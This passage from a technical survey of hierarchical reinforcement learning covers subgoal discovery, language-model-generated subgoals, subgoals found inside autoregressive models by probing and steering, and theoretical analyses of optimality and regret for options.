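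Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that most discovery methods make such subgoals far too specific. In what they call state-reaching, the option has to recreate every aspect of a state, including those that don't matter. Suppose a robot's subgoal is to hold a cup, and there are ten other objects on the table, each in one of two positions. The robot could then be holding the cup in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete states, and a state-reaching agent would treat each one as a different subgoal. An option for just one of these states is hard to learn and rarely useful again.

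Their agent works out which features made a state novel and ignores the rest. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it does this in several steps:

1. The agent follows an option to one of its existing subgoals, then explores from there with a policy that seeks novelty.
2. If the most novel state it finds scores more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent compares it with up to 15 less novel states from around the same time.
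3. A pretrained vision model divides the image into candidate features, such as the player, a key or a skull.
4. An attribution method estimates how much each feature contributed to the rise in novelty, and the agent keeps those that contributed unusually much.
5. The agent creates an option whose subgoal is to make those features match again. The option gets its subgoal reward and stops when they do.

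In simpler environments, the agent replaces one feature at a time with the same feature from a less novel state and checks whether the novelty falls. The task's reward can influence which subgoal the agent pursues, but the agent uses only novelty to decide whether to create a new one.

Bagaria and colleagues compared this agent with three others. R2D2 is a flat agent that explores by taking occasional random actions, and CFN is a flat agent with a novelty bonus. The third, Pixel Equality, finds subgoals in the same way as the new agent but requires the whole image to match. The three tests were a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, a taxi task in which the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger, and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Over five runs, the new agent had the best final results in all three tests. Pixel Equality beat CFN in the locked-door task but did worse in the other two.

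This comparison mixes two effects, because an agent that fails to reach its current subgoal also gets fewer chances to discover new ones. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which both hierarchical agents received the same fixed set of novel states and built their own subgoals from them. Over four runs, the agent that selected features finished with a score of about 1,100, while Pixel Equality scored 0.

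This is good evidence that ignoring irrelevant features helps, but Pixel Equality is an extreme form of state-reaching. It allows almost no difference between two images, so a change in the score display or an enemy's position is enough to make a subgoal fail. FuN and Director also use whole-state goals, but they reward partial matches in a learned space, and the experiments did not include either.

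In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a typical subgoal applied in about 71 states, and the number of options levelled off at around 200. Some subgoals were easy to understand, such as having the sword near the skulls. Others were oddly specific, such as picking up a key with exactly one life left. One required only that the player be in a certain part of the screen, so the agent could achieve it in several rooms. The agent also created subgoals that depended on moving enemies, which it couldn't control. The vision model also affects the results, because it tends to divide an image into objects and may miss other kinds of features.

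### Giving the agent some guidance

People can also steer discovery without listing the skills. In one version of DIAYN's ant experiment, the classifier received only the position of the robot's centre of mass. Holding a joint at a different angle then earned almost no reward, so the skills had to move the robot around. Performance on the waypoint task improved.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, gave an agent more guidance in *NetHack*, a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of turns. They wrote five reward functions, for revealing more of the map, returning to a higher level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The high-level policy chooses a weight for each, and the low-level policy maximises the weighted sum for up to 128 steps. The agent can therefore combine rewards written by people into behaviours that nobody specified.

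Unlike DIAYN, this agent learns with a task reward from the start, given for revealing the map. Over 40 billion steps, it learned more slowly at first than the comparison methods, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished with a higher return. Adding reward functions generally improved its results, whereas it worsened those of an earlier method that had to pick one reward function at a time.

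Matthews and colleagues also varied how much weight the high-level policy gave to distant rewards, but this made little difference. They concluded that the hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration, not by letting the agent reason further ahead.

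## Do language models and other sequence models supply subgoals?

The five reward functions in the *NetHack* experiment came from people who knew the game. A large language model can supply similar knowledge because it has learned from a lot of text about how people do things. If someone asks it how to get through a locked door, the answer will probably include finding the key. Some researchers use such answers as subgoals for a reinforcement learner to pursue. Others look inside sequence models, the broader class that includes language models, for subgoals that training produced without anyone asking for them.

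### Testing several proposals

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, don't assume that a language model's first plan is a good one. Their method, SKILL-LR, tries out several:

1. A language model receives a description of the environment and proposes several ways to divide the task into subgoals.
2. A separate agent trains with each proposal, and the method keeps the proposal that brings the highest average return.
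3. At each step, a vision-language model compares the screen image with the text of each subgoal and selects the best match as the current one.
4. The language model writes several candidate reward functions for these subgoals. The method checks that they work in the environment, and the language model then picks one.
5. Another network uses the output of that function to predict the episode's return. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the prediction.

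If picking up a key raises the predicted return from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.4 instead of waiting until the end of the episode.

In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The best proposal had three subgoals: pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. It did better than a more detailed five-part version that also listed walking to the key and to the door.

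Over four runs, SKILL-LR learned faster than all four comparison methods, including a version whose language-model reward ignored the current subgoal. A flat agent with only the task's reward eventually caught up, and in some cases finished about 5% ahead. SKILL-LR also needs extra experience for the training runs that test the proposals.

The evidence from a harder task with two locked doors is weaker. Only SKILL-LR and the flat agent trained successfully in all three runs. Two of the other methods failed numerically in two runs each, and another failed this way in all three, so the comparison partly measures how stable their code was.

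The vision-language model was trained on labels derived from the simulator's internal record of whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. A robot's camera would not provide this record. The labels could also be wrong. When the agent dropped the key after opening the door, the label went back to picking up the key, while the vision-language model correctly selected the goal.

### Asking the language model once

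Querying a language model throughout a task is slow. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses one only before training. Its test environment is TextCraft, a simplified text version of *Minecraft* in which the agent gathers materials and combines them in the right order to make a target item.

The language model reads 50 examples of successful play and writes two short programs. One divides any example into segments that each end at a subgoal, and the other checks whether the agent has reached a given subgoal. The low-level policy learns to imitate the actions in each segment, and the high-level policy learns to imitate the sequence of subgoals.

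Both policies then practise in a learned simulation of the game. If the low-level policy can't reach a subgoal within a set number of steps, the simulation puts the high-level policy back where it was. Training reinforces only the sequences that produce the target item, and gives each choice more weight when the sequence is shorter. The high-level policy can therefore learn to choose different subgoals when the language model's original ones don't work.

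SCOPE succeeded in 56% of tasks, compared with 52% for ADaPT, a hierarchical agent that queries a language model as it plays. SCOPE took an average of 3.0 seconds per game and ADaPT took 164.4, but the systems ran on different hardware, and ADaPT used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SCOPE's subgoals may be suboptimal and hard to interpret, even though a language model wrote the program that defines them.

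### When a sensible plan does not fit the environment

A subgoal can sound reasonable but be impossible to achieve. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in *Crafter*, a survival game in which an agent has to collect wood and place a table before it can make a wooden sword. If a plan leaves out the table, the agent can spend many steps trying to make the sword without earning the subgoal reward.

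They attribute such failures to two causes. Language models may not know the rules of a particular environment, and a model that checks its own plan tends to repeat the errors it made when writing it. Their system addresses both:

1. Before training, a language model extracts a list of subgoals from a paper describing the game and from part of its source code, along with what each subgoal requires and what it changes. The system turns these into a graph of which subgoals depend on which.
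2. During play, one language model uses the graph and the current observation to write several plans.
3. A second one criticises and ranks the plans, and a third revises them if necessary.
4. A tracker gives the agent extra reward for completing subgoals in the current plan, and adjusts the weights in the graph according to the agent's progress.

Fan and colleagues report that this guided the agent effectively across the game's 22 tasks. But the method starts with a written account of the rules, including some of the code that enforces them, and a robot in an unfamiliar building would have no equivalent.

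*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) measured how closely plans from Qwen-2.5 14B, a language model small enough to run locally, matched a reference list of subgoals before any reinforcement learning. On average, the plans covered just over half of the correct subgoals. They contained eight subgoals each, where about 3.6 would have been enough, and an average of 5.3 of the eight matched nothing on the list. Many of the unmatched subgoals were small movements, such as turning to face a wall, whereas the list had larger steps such as "go to the key".

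The test counted a proposal as a match if it contained at least half of the important words in a correct subgoal, so it may have rejected good proposals that were worded differently. Larger and more recent models may also do better. Still, a plan full of small movements loses much of the advantage of using subgoals.

A subgoal that normally works can fail in an unusual case. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and opens only with a push and a jiggle, so an agent limited to its standard door-opening skill can't get through. Testing several proposals, as SKILL-LR does, can show which one works best, but it can't help if they all fail in the same case.

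A language model can also be the agent itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that write a subgoal in words and then take several actions towards it, such as calls to software tools. The same model may write the subgoal, choose the actions and decide when to replace the subgoal. This raises the problem of termination again, because the agent should keep a subgoal until it is complete or no longer makes sense, but may not learn to do this reliably from training. The subgoals are easy to read, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its actions.

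### Subgoals in a model trained to predict actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for subgoals that nobody had put into words. An autoregressive model predicts each item in a sequence from the ones before it, as language models do with pieces of text. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch to predict the actions of agents moving around a simulated environment.

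Each task was a course of coloured squares that the agent had to visit in a set order. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode. There were two versions:

| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Moves one square at a time | Four-legged robot with eight joints |
| Layout | 7 × 7 squares, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4 × 4 squares, 4 colours, 1 wall |
| One subgoal | A fixed pair of colours, one after the other | A single colour |
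| Training courses | 3 subgoals each | 3 subgoals each |
| Test course | 6 subgoals | 4 subgoals |
| Maximum length | 100 steps | 500 steps |

The layout changed from one episode to the next, so the model could not simply memorise a route. The test courses also required unfamiliar changes of subgoal. In the grid world, with subgoals numbered 1 to 4, the test course is 1–2–3–4–1–2, and none of the 16 training courses has 1 followed directly by 2, 2 by 3, 3 by 4 or 4 by 1.

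The training data recorded what skilled agents observed and did, without rewards or subgoal labels. The model learned mainly to predict the next action, but also the next observation, which had a separate weight in the training loss. An agent's next action is easier to predict with a good estimate of its subgoal, so training encourages the model to form one internally.

To find out whether this had happened, Kobayashi and colleagues used linear probes on the grid-world model. These are simple classifiers, trained here to identify the current subgoal from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals.

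The probe was only 50% accurate, but some errors are unavoidable because an agent heading for red may start with the same moves as one heading for green. The probability the probe assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the agent moved and its destination became clearer.

### Steering the model towards a subgoal

A probe can show that activations contain information about a subgoal, but the model might not use that information. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activations would change the behaviour. For each subgoal they trained a controller, a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

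e ← e + Ue.

They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the controllers using the true subgoal labels, then switched the controllers on in the order the test course required. The model completed these new, longer courses with a high success rate, and did best when the controllers acted near the middle layer. One small change to the activations could therefore direct many steps of behaviour, including the movements of the ant's joints.

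The strength of this effect depended on how they trained the model. In the grid world, longer training helped, as did a moderate weight on predicting observations. With a very low weight, some models developed no usable subgoals, though the researchers suspect this is specific to their environment.

### Finding the subgoals without labels

The next step was to discover the subgoals and the times to switch between them without labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the trained model, which they call the base model, and added a second network, the metacontroller. It has three main parts:

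- an encoder, which proposes a code z̃ made up of eight numbers;
- a switching gate β between 0 and 1, which decides how much of the new code to use;
- a decoder, which turns the resulting code z into a controller matrix U.

The gate combines the proposal with the previous code:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

The gate keeps the old code when β is 0 and replaces it with the new code when β is 1, so it acts as a termination function.

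During this training, the encoder has access to the whole recorded episode, including the future, because an agent's destination may not be clear until it arrives. The gate uses only the past, so it can still work when the agent is acting and the future is unknown.

The metacontroller learns by minimising

Σ [−ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) + α KL(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I))],

where a is an action and o an observation. The first term is the error in predicting actions. The second is a penalty for the information in the codes. It measures how far the encoder's distribution, with mean μ and variance Σ, is from a standard normal distribution. When the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can return to the standard distribution and avoid the penalty. This makes it cheaper to keep a code than to keep sending new information.

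After training, the gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and its openings matched the recorded agent's subgoal changes almost perfectly. This happened even though the objective had no term for subgoals and no explicit limit on the number of switches. Option-critic, by contrast, usually needs an extra rule, such as a deliberation cost, to keep its options from becoming too short.

The codes were less reliable than the timing. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them 30 steps into episodes with other layouts. The ant reached the chosen colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the code. For changes of subgoal that never occurred in training, inserting a code raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly influence where the ant goes, but someone who labelled one "go to blue" would often be wrong about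 what the ant did next.

### Reinforcement learning over codes

Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes to learn the test courses, with a single reward for completing the whole course. In their method, internal RL, the base model, gate and decoder all stay fixed. A new high-level policy replaces the encoder:

1. The policy reads the base model's activations, past and present, and chooses a code.
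2. The decoder turns the code into a controller, which steers the base model.
3. The base model selects elementary actions until the gate passes a threshold.
4. The policy chooses another code, and the process repeats until the episode ends.

Standard reinforcement learning would instead adjust the base model by sampling its individual actions. Sampling this way had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing a test course, so a million attempts would all fail about 37% of the time. The learning algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its batch, so it learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails.

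Choosing subgoals shrinks this search. If each code in the grid world reliably produced one of the four subgoals, a random sequence of six would be right on average once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The real codes are less reliable, but even partial control over subgoals makes early successes far more common.

Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. The results cover 30 runs for each method, from three metacontrollers trained on each of ten base models. For the ant, the researchers report success relative to the skilled agents that produced the data. Those agents completed the test course in 70% of their attempts, so a score of 100% would mean completing it in 70% of attempts.

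Four other methods failed to learn within a million episodes:

- standard reinforcement learning on the base model's individual actions;
- CompILE, a 2019 method that also discovers skills from unlabelled recordings;
- a metacontroller that had to accept a new code at every step;
- a metacontroller trained together with the base model.

The metacontroller that switched at every step often succeeded early on, so changing activations helped exploration even without lasting codes, but reinforcement learning could not build on those successes. In the four-rooms experiments, by contrast, option-critic agents kept most of their advantage even when every option lasted only one step. For the metacontroller, longer-lasting codes seem to have been essential for credit assignment, although the comparison is imperfect because the every-step version also had to switch at every step while learning its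 codes.

The comparison with earlier hierarchical methods is also limited. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) presents HiSD, a newer method that finds skills by dividing recordings into visually similar segments and then looking for repeated patterns. HiSD consistently outperformed CompILE in *Minecraft* and the related game *Craftax*, so CompILE may no longer be a strong baseline. Kobayashi and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its performance on the test course, so the reported results may be better than someone would get on a new course without further tuning.

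### Why the base model had to stay frozen

The failure of joint training led to the most informative experiment, in which Kobayashi and colleagues varied α, the weight on the information penalty. They plotted the amount of information in the codes (the rate) against the error in predicting actions (the distortion). Useful codes should reduce the error a lot while carrying little information.

With a frozen base model, the error dropped sharply at the point where the gate began to switch in line with the true subgoals. This matters because the objective is the error plus α times the information, and a sharp drop means that a range of α values can favor switching at the subgoals. In an invented example, one code for the whole episode contains 1 unit of information and leaves an error of 9, switching at each subgoal uses 4 units and leaves an error of 4, and more detailed codes use 8 units and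 leave an error of 3. Switching at each subgoal is then best for any α between 0.25 and about 1.67.

When both networks trained together, this sharp drop disappeared. For most values of α, the gate opened only once, at the very start of the episode, producing a degenerate option, as when one option takes over in option-critic. This is probably because a base model that is still learning can adapt to a single code that describes the whole course. A frozen model can't adapt this way, so the metacontroller has to work with the subgoals the model already represents.

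In the ant environment, joint training failed even though it started from a pretrained base model, so the model also had to stay fixed after pretraining. This evidence is narrower than the 30-run comparison because, for these plots, the researchers used one randomly chosen base model, repeated the training ten times at each setting, and judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals.

### How far the result extends

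Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the success of internal RL should "be taken with care", because their experiments were so controlled. They built every course from a small set of subgoals, so the metacontroller had a correct division to find. Many real tasks have no such list, and people might reasonably divide them in several ways.

The metacontroller's training recordings were also unusually clean. The base model could learn subgoals from agents that sometimes acted at random, but the metacontroller compressed those subgoals into codes better when the agents behaved almost optimally, so the researchers removed the random variation from its training data. Recordings of people at work would contain mistakes, interruptions and changes of plan.

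They suggest applying the method to reasoning in large language models, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a test at that scale or independently replicated the original results. The programmer lucidrains (2025) released an independent implementation, *metacontroller*. By early 2026 contributors had brought it to an "initial working state" in another grid world, but they did not report success rates.

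*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) applies a related idea, training a network to choose subgoals by passing its choices through a frozen model that predicts their outcomes. In an ant maze, this method succeeded in 70.7% of attempts, compared with 59.3% for a version that learned to output the next state directly. It also did better in a four-rooms task but worse in two others. All runs used the same frozen model, and the paper calls the ant result suggestive rather than conclusive. The experiment compares using the frozen model with bypassing it, so it doesn't test whether training everything together would have destroyed the subgoals.

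## How much is gained or lost by acting through subgoals?

Once an agent's subgoals are fixed, they affect both how good its behaviour can eventually become and how quickly it improves. An agent whose subgoals rule out the best behaviour can still do better than a flat agent, which may never get close to that behaviour in the time available.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

In his MAXQ paper, Dietterich distinguished three standards for a policy:

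- An optimal policy brings the highest return of any policy for the task.
- A hierarchically optimal policy brings the highest return of any policy that the hierarchy allows.
- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

For example, a robot has to reach a goal elsewhere in a building and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Its hierarchy has two subtasks, leaving the room and then walking to the goal. The nearest door is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal. Another door is 4 steps from the robot and 5 from the goal. A hatch is 3 steps from the robot and 3 from the goal, but the designer did not give the first subtask the action that opens it.

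| Standard | Way out | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Hatch | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Far door | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Recursively optimal | Near door | 2 + 10 = 12 |

A low-level policy rewarded only for leaving the room takes the near door, because nothing that happens afterwards affects its reward. More training won't help, since the policy is already optimal for its subtask. The loss also has no limit, because the recursively optimal policy would use the near door even if that left 1,000 steps to the goal.

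Designers can cut the route from 12 steps to 9 by adding an exit reward equal to the value of the rest of the task. The near door is then worth −2 − 10 = −12 and the far door −4 − 5 = −9, so the low-level policy chooses the far one. Option-critic trains its options this way, whereas many goal-based systems give no reward for what follows a subgoal. Designers can also replace the first subtask with two, one for each door, and let the high-level policy choose between them, but neither this nor the exit reward makes the hatch available.

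Dietterich designed MAXQ to aim for recursive optimality because it lets the agent reuse subtask policies in other tasks. The policy for reaching the nearest exit stays correct for its subtask wherever the goal is, while a policy that has learned to take the far door may need retraining whenever the goal moves.

### The cost of seeing an option through

Even a well-chosen option can become a poor choice while it is running. If a gust of wind carries a drone past its next waypoint, an agent that completes every option has to send it back. Sutton and colleagues pointed out this kind of loss in 1999 and proposed letting the agent interrupt an option when a better one is available.

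*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) argues that interrupting options recovers only part of the loss. The paper separates execution loss, which comes from completing every option when the agent acts, from policy loss, which comes from training the high-level policy as if it had to complete every option. That training can teach the policy to make different choices.

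Their example is a corridor that loops around an obstacle. The goal is at the top left corner, and the agent starts one step from the bottom right corner. The goal is 12 steps away by the left side and 14 by the right, and each step costs 1. A subgoal is always a square exactly five steps from the agent, so the agent always has two to choose from. Its low-level policy then takes the shortest path to the chosen subgoal.

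Two corners have a random effect. When the agent enters the bottom left corner, it has a 50% chance of moving two extra squares up the left side. When it enters the bottom right corner, it has a 50% chance of jumping to the top right, five steps from the goal.

If the agent has to complete each option, neither effect helps. On the left, its first subgoal is one square above the corner, so after a lucky move it has to step back down, and the route takes 12 steps with or without the lucky move. On the right, it has to walk back from the top corner to a subgoal halfway up the side, and the route always takes 14 steps. The best high-level policy under this rule therefore goes left.

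An agent that keeps the same high-level policy but chooses a new subgoal at every step can use the lucky move on the left. It then needs 10 steps half the time and 12 the rest, or 11 on average.

Training the high-level policy for this way of acting changes the route. The agent takes one step to the bottom right corner. If it doesn't jump, it steps out of the corner and back in, at a cost of two steps, until it does. On average, it needs one such retry, so the total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. The four returns are:

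| High-level policy trained for | Completing each option | Choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Completing each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

The execution loss is 1 and the policy loss is 3, so interruption alone would recover only a quarter of the total loss. The bottom left entry shows that a policy trained with interruption can do worse than the original if it later has to complete its options.

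The subgoals that the best policy selects do not reliably show where the agent is going. For example, from the square above the bottom right corner, the policy selects a subgoal near the far end of the bottom corridor. The agent takes one step towards it, into the corner, and may then jump to the top of the loop.

### Why deeper hierarchies need an extra condition

Liu and Jing prove that, in a hierarchy with two levels, the returns always fall in the same order as in the example:

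−8 ≥ −11 ≥ −12 ≥ −14.

The proof compares policies that are each exactly optimal for the way of acting they were trained for, and it holds the rest of the hierarchy fixed. It does not guarantee that a partly trained agent will improve if it starts interrupting its options.

With three or more levels, letting every level choose again at each step can make even an optimal agent worse. Suppose a delivery robot's top level selects a building, its middle level selects a room, and its bottom level selects movements. When the levels choose again, the top level can keep the same building, but it can't stop the middle level, which follows its own reward, from switching to a room that is worse for the delivery.

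The result still holds if the hierarchy meets what Liu and Jing call a compatibility condition, which requires every subtask that a lower level can select to be available to the top level too. The top level could then select the room directly, so reconsidering would not remove any choice the agent had before. Deep hierarchies don't usually meet this condition, because the middle level is there so that the top level doesn't have to make those choices.

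### Committing while learning, reconsidering while acting

Despite these results, committing to an option is useful for gathering experience. If an agent interrupts an option before it reaches its subgoal, the option gets little practice at the end of its route, and other options choose the actions that follow. Liu and Jing's main method therefore has the agent complete each option during training, but updates the high-level policy's values as if that policy could choose an option at every step.

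They tested this with option-critic in the four rooms, in two kinds of random environment. In one, a chance event could send the agent to a random neighbouring square. In the other, it could send the agent to a random square anywhere in the grid. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when the chance of such an event was one in three:

| Chance event and number of options | Ordinary training, completing options | Same policies, choosing again at every step | Trained for choosing again |
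|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring square, 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Neighbouring square, 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Any square, 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Any square, 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Both changes reduced the average in all 12 settings tested, though some differences were small compared with the variation between agents. In the first row, the ordinary agents' results varied so much that a few very poor ones may account for much of the gap.

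In the two settings that Liu and Jing examined most closely, agents learned less well when they chose again at every step from the beginning of training. This supports committing to a choice during training, but their other study, *When Do Options Help?*, found little difference between learned termination and options that always stopped after one step. The benefit of commitment evidently depends on the environment and the training settings.

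Interrupting subgoals also helped hierarchical actor-critic, in which subgoals are states that the low-level policy tries to reach. On an ant navigation task with random disturbances added, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% over ten runs, with no further training. On three other robot tasks, it rose by only two or three percentage points, and on two of them the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Reconsidering a subgoal matters most when chance events can change which subgoal is best.

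### What the regret bounds promise

These comparisons concern policies after training. Regret also counts the reward an agent loses while it learns, compared with following the best policy from the start. A bound on regret gives a maximum for this loss without running the agent.

*Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) derives such a bound for an agent with a fixed set of options. The algorithm estimates each option's rewards, destinations and duration, with a margin of error for each. It then follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment these margins allow. If the real environment is less favourable, the agent uses the new data to correct its estimates. The agent therefore tries options that are still uncertain, and drops those that the data show to be poor.

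With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a flat agent is

D S √(A T).

The bound for the agent with options is at most

(D′ √S + L) √(S O n) + T(ρ − ρ′).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and O the number of options. T is the number of elementary steps, n is the number of decisions, and L is the longest time an option can last. D is the environment's diameter, the average time the agent needs to travel by the quickest route between the two states furthest apart. D′ is the same quantity for an agent that can use only options.

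Options can help by reducing n, the number of decisions the agent makes. If each option lasts ten steps, n is a tenth of the number of steps, T, so √n is about 3.2 times smaller than √T.

The last term is the total reward the agent loses because its options don't let it follow the best policy. The best average reward per step is ρ without restrictions and ρ′ with the options, so the agent loses ρ − ρ′ per step. If that difference is 0.01, the loss is 10,000 after a million steps and 1 million after 100 million steps. The other term grows only with the square root of time, so it becomes about 10 times larger when the number of steps becomes 100 times larger. Any permanent loss per step therefore eventually outweighs whatever the agent gained from learning faster.

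Fruit and Lazaric give conditions under which the bound with options is lower in the long run. The options must allow an optimal policy, there must be no more options than elementary actions, and every option must have a maximum duration. If the longest one lasts no more than D√S steps, the remaining condition is roughly that

shortest average duration > (1 + D′/D)².

Options must therefore last more than 4 steps on average if the option set leaves the diameter unchanged, and more than 9 if it doubles the diameter.

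Letting the agent use elementary actions as well as options avoids the permanent loss, because the best policy is then always available. But the shortest "option" now lasts one step and the agent has more choices than before, so these conditions no longer guarantee an improvement. They are sufficient but not necessary, so the agent may still learn faster in practice.

The requirement for a maximum duration excludes many realistic options. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip may return to a place it has just left, so there is no fixed limit on how long its option can take. For such options, the bound eventually becomes worse than a flat agent's. Fruit and Lazaric could not say whether this is a real weakness of options or a by-product of their proof.

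### Why stopping points matter

Fruit and Lazaric illustrate the conditions with an open d-by-d grid. The agent has four options, one for each direction, and each moves it from 1 to m squares, with every distance equally likely. There are as many options as elementary actions, and the best policy is still available, so any gain must come from how the options change exploration.

For a large grid, the ratio of the two bounds is at most about

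(1 + 2m²/d) √(2/(m + 1)).

When d is 100, the ratio is about 0.83 for m = 4, which favours options, and about 1.28 for m = 10, which favours elementary actions. Longer options mean fewer decisions but make it harder to reach a particular square. In simulations, regret likewise fell below that of a flat agent at first as m increased, then rose above it.

A small change to the options removes the advantage. If each option moves the agent exactly m squares, there may be no sequence of options that leads to a neighbouring square, and the agent then has to reach the target and restart at a random place before it can get there. The diameter grows by a factor of 1 + m², and no value of m meets the conditions for an improvement. According to Fruit and Lazaric, the best policy is still available with these options, so subgoals can permit excellent behaviour but make it very slow to learn.

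*An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) studies tasks divided into episodes of H steps. It shows that the regret bound depends largely on the number of decisions per episode, d, which is roughly H divided by the average duration of an option. In a 100-step episode, switching from ten-step to twenty-step options reduces d from 10 to 5, which roughly halves the main term of the bound. This again assumes that the options don't exclude the best policy.

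Repetition can also make a hierarchy worthwhile. If a building has many identical rooms, an agent can learn to cross one and reuse that skill in the others. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wen, Precup and colleagues relate regret for such problems to how similar the parts are and how complex each part is. But Liu and Jing point out that the number of subtasks needed to guarantee an optimal plan in that framework grows exponentially, which makes the guarantee impractical.

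### When the agent has to learn its options too

All these bounds assume that the options' policies are already known. Drappo and colleagues also analysed an agent that has to learn those policies but is told where each option may start and when it stops. It learns every option first, then learns to choose among them. Its regret bound grows with K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes, compared with K^(1/2) for a flat agent. After a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000, so the flat agent has the better bound in the long run.

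The hierarchical agent can have the better bound for a limited time. Suppose each option covers a fraction α of the states, actions and time steps of the whole problem. The advantage then lasts for at most about

H²S²A / (α¹⁶O²)

episodes. Halving α multiplies this limit by 65,536, so the comparison strongly favours hierarchies with small subtasks. The formula leaves out constants and some of the cost of learning the high-level policy, and it compares two upper bounds, either of which might be far above the real regret. It is better evidence of what matters than of when to switch methods.

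Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, removed the K^(2/3) growth by training the two levels in turn. The high-level policy learns while the options' policies are frozen, then the two switch. Both phases run for the same number of episodes, which doubles each time the cycle repeats. Freezing one level at a time avoids the problems caused by changing targets when both levels learn together.

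They compare their bound with the lowest regret that any flat algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems, which is a more demanding test than comparing two upper bounds. The ratio is at most about

C₁ √(O d / (A H)) + C₂ √(O α³),

where α is now the longest option's share of the episode. With 8 actions, 4 options, 100-step episodes and ten-step options, the square roots are 0.22 and 0.06. If C₁ and C₂ were both 1, the ratio would be about 0.29.

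C₁ and C₂ measure how much more often the best policy visits some states than the agent's current policy does. They can be very large if the agent rarely visits a state that the best policy often visits. In the example, the guaranteed advantage disappears once both exceed about 3.5. Drappo and colleagues call the coefficients one of the main limitations of their analysis, and don't know whether a better proof could remove them.

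The simplified bounds also apply only after very long training. For the high-level part alone, with fixed options, the simplified bound requires at least H⁴S³Od episodes, which is 4 × 10¹⁵ with 100 states and the other numbers from the example.

The most important assumption is that, in the problem being solved, any policy that is best for an option considered alone is also best for the whole task. A taxi task satisfies this if the best way to drive between two points is the same whether or not there is a passenger to drop off afterwards. The robot with two doors does not satisfy it, because the quickest way out of the room is not part of the quickest route to the goal. Even if both levels learned perfectly, the robot could still settle on the 12-step route.

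### Do hierarchical agents learn better in practice?

Options don't always help, even in small problems. Jong, Hester and Stone made this point in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which Fruit and Lazaric cite as evidence that options can make learning worse. The paper connects the effect to exploration. Options change which states an agent visits while it is still behaving almost at random, which can take it away from the reward. The doorway option in the seven-state graph did this when the agent started next to its goal.

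Better exploration also explains most of the improvement when hierarchy helps, according to *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Nachum and colleagues, who had developed HIRO, tested the claimed benefits of hierarchy separately and found that flat agents with exploration methods inspired by hierarchy performed about as well as hierarchical ones. In their tasks, an agent needed to try long, consistent courses of action, but it didn't necessarily need a high-level policy to choose them.

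More recent experiments mostly support this conclusion. Matthews and colleagues reached it in *NetHack*, and *When Do Options Help?* found that a single option with more random actions could match eight options in a small grid. SKILL-LR learned faster than a flat agent in DoorKey, but the flat agent eventually caught up. Although these agents differ in many ways, the hierarchy helped each of them most with finding rewards early.

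Ordinary flat agents still fail at some tasks. Liu and Jing report that the flat versions of their algorithms failed to train effectively on the ant navigation and four-rooms tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues' flat agent never learned to complete its long courses within a million episodes, while their hierarchical agent did. But neither comparison included flat agents with the exploration methods from the 2019 study, so it is unclear whether flat agents with better exploration could have learned these tasks without subgoals.

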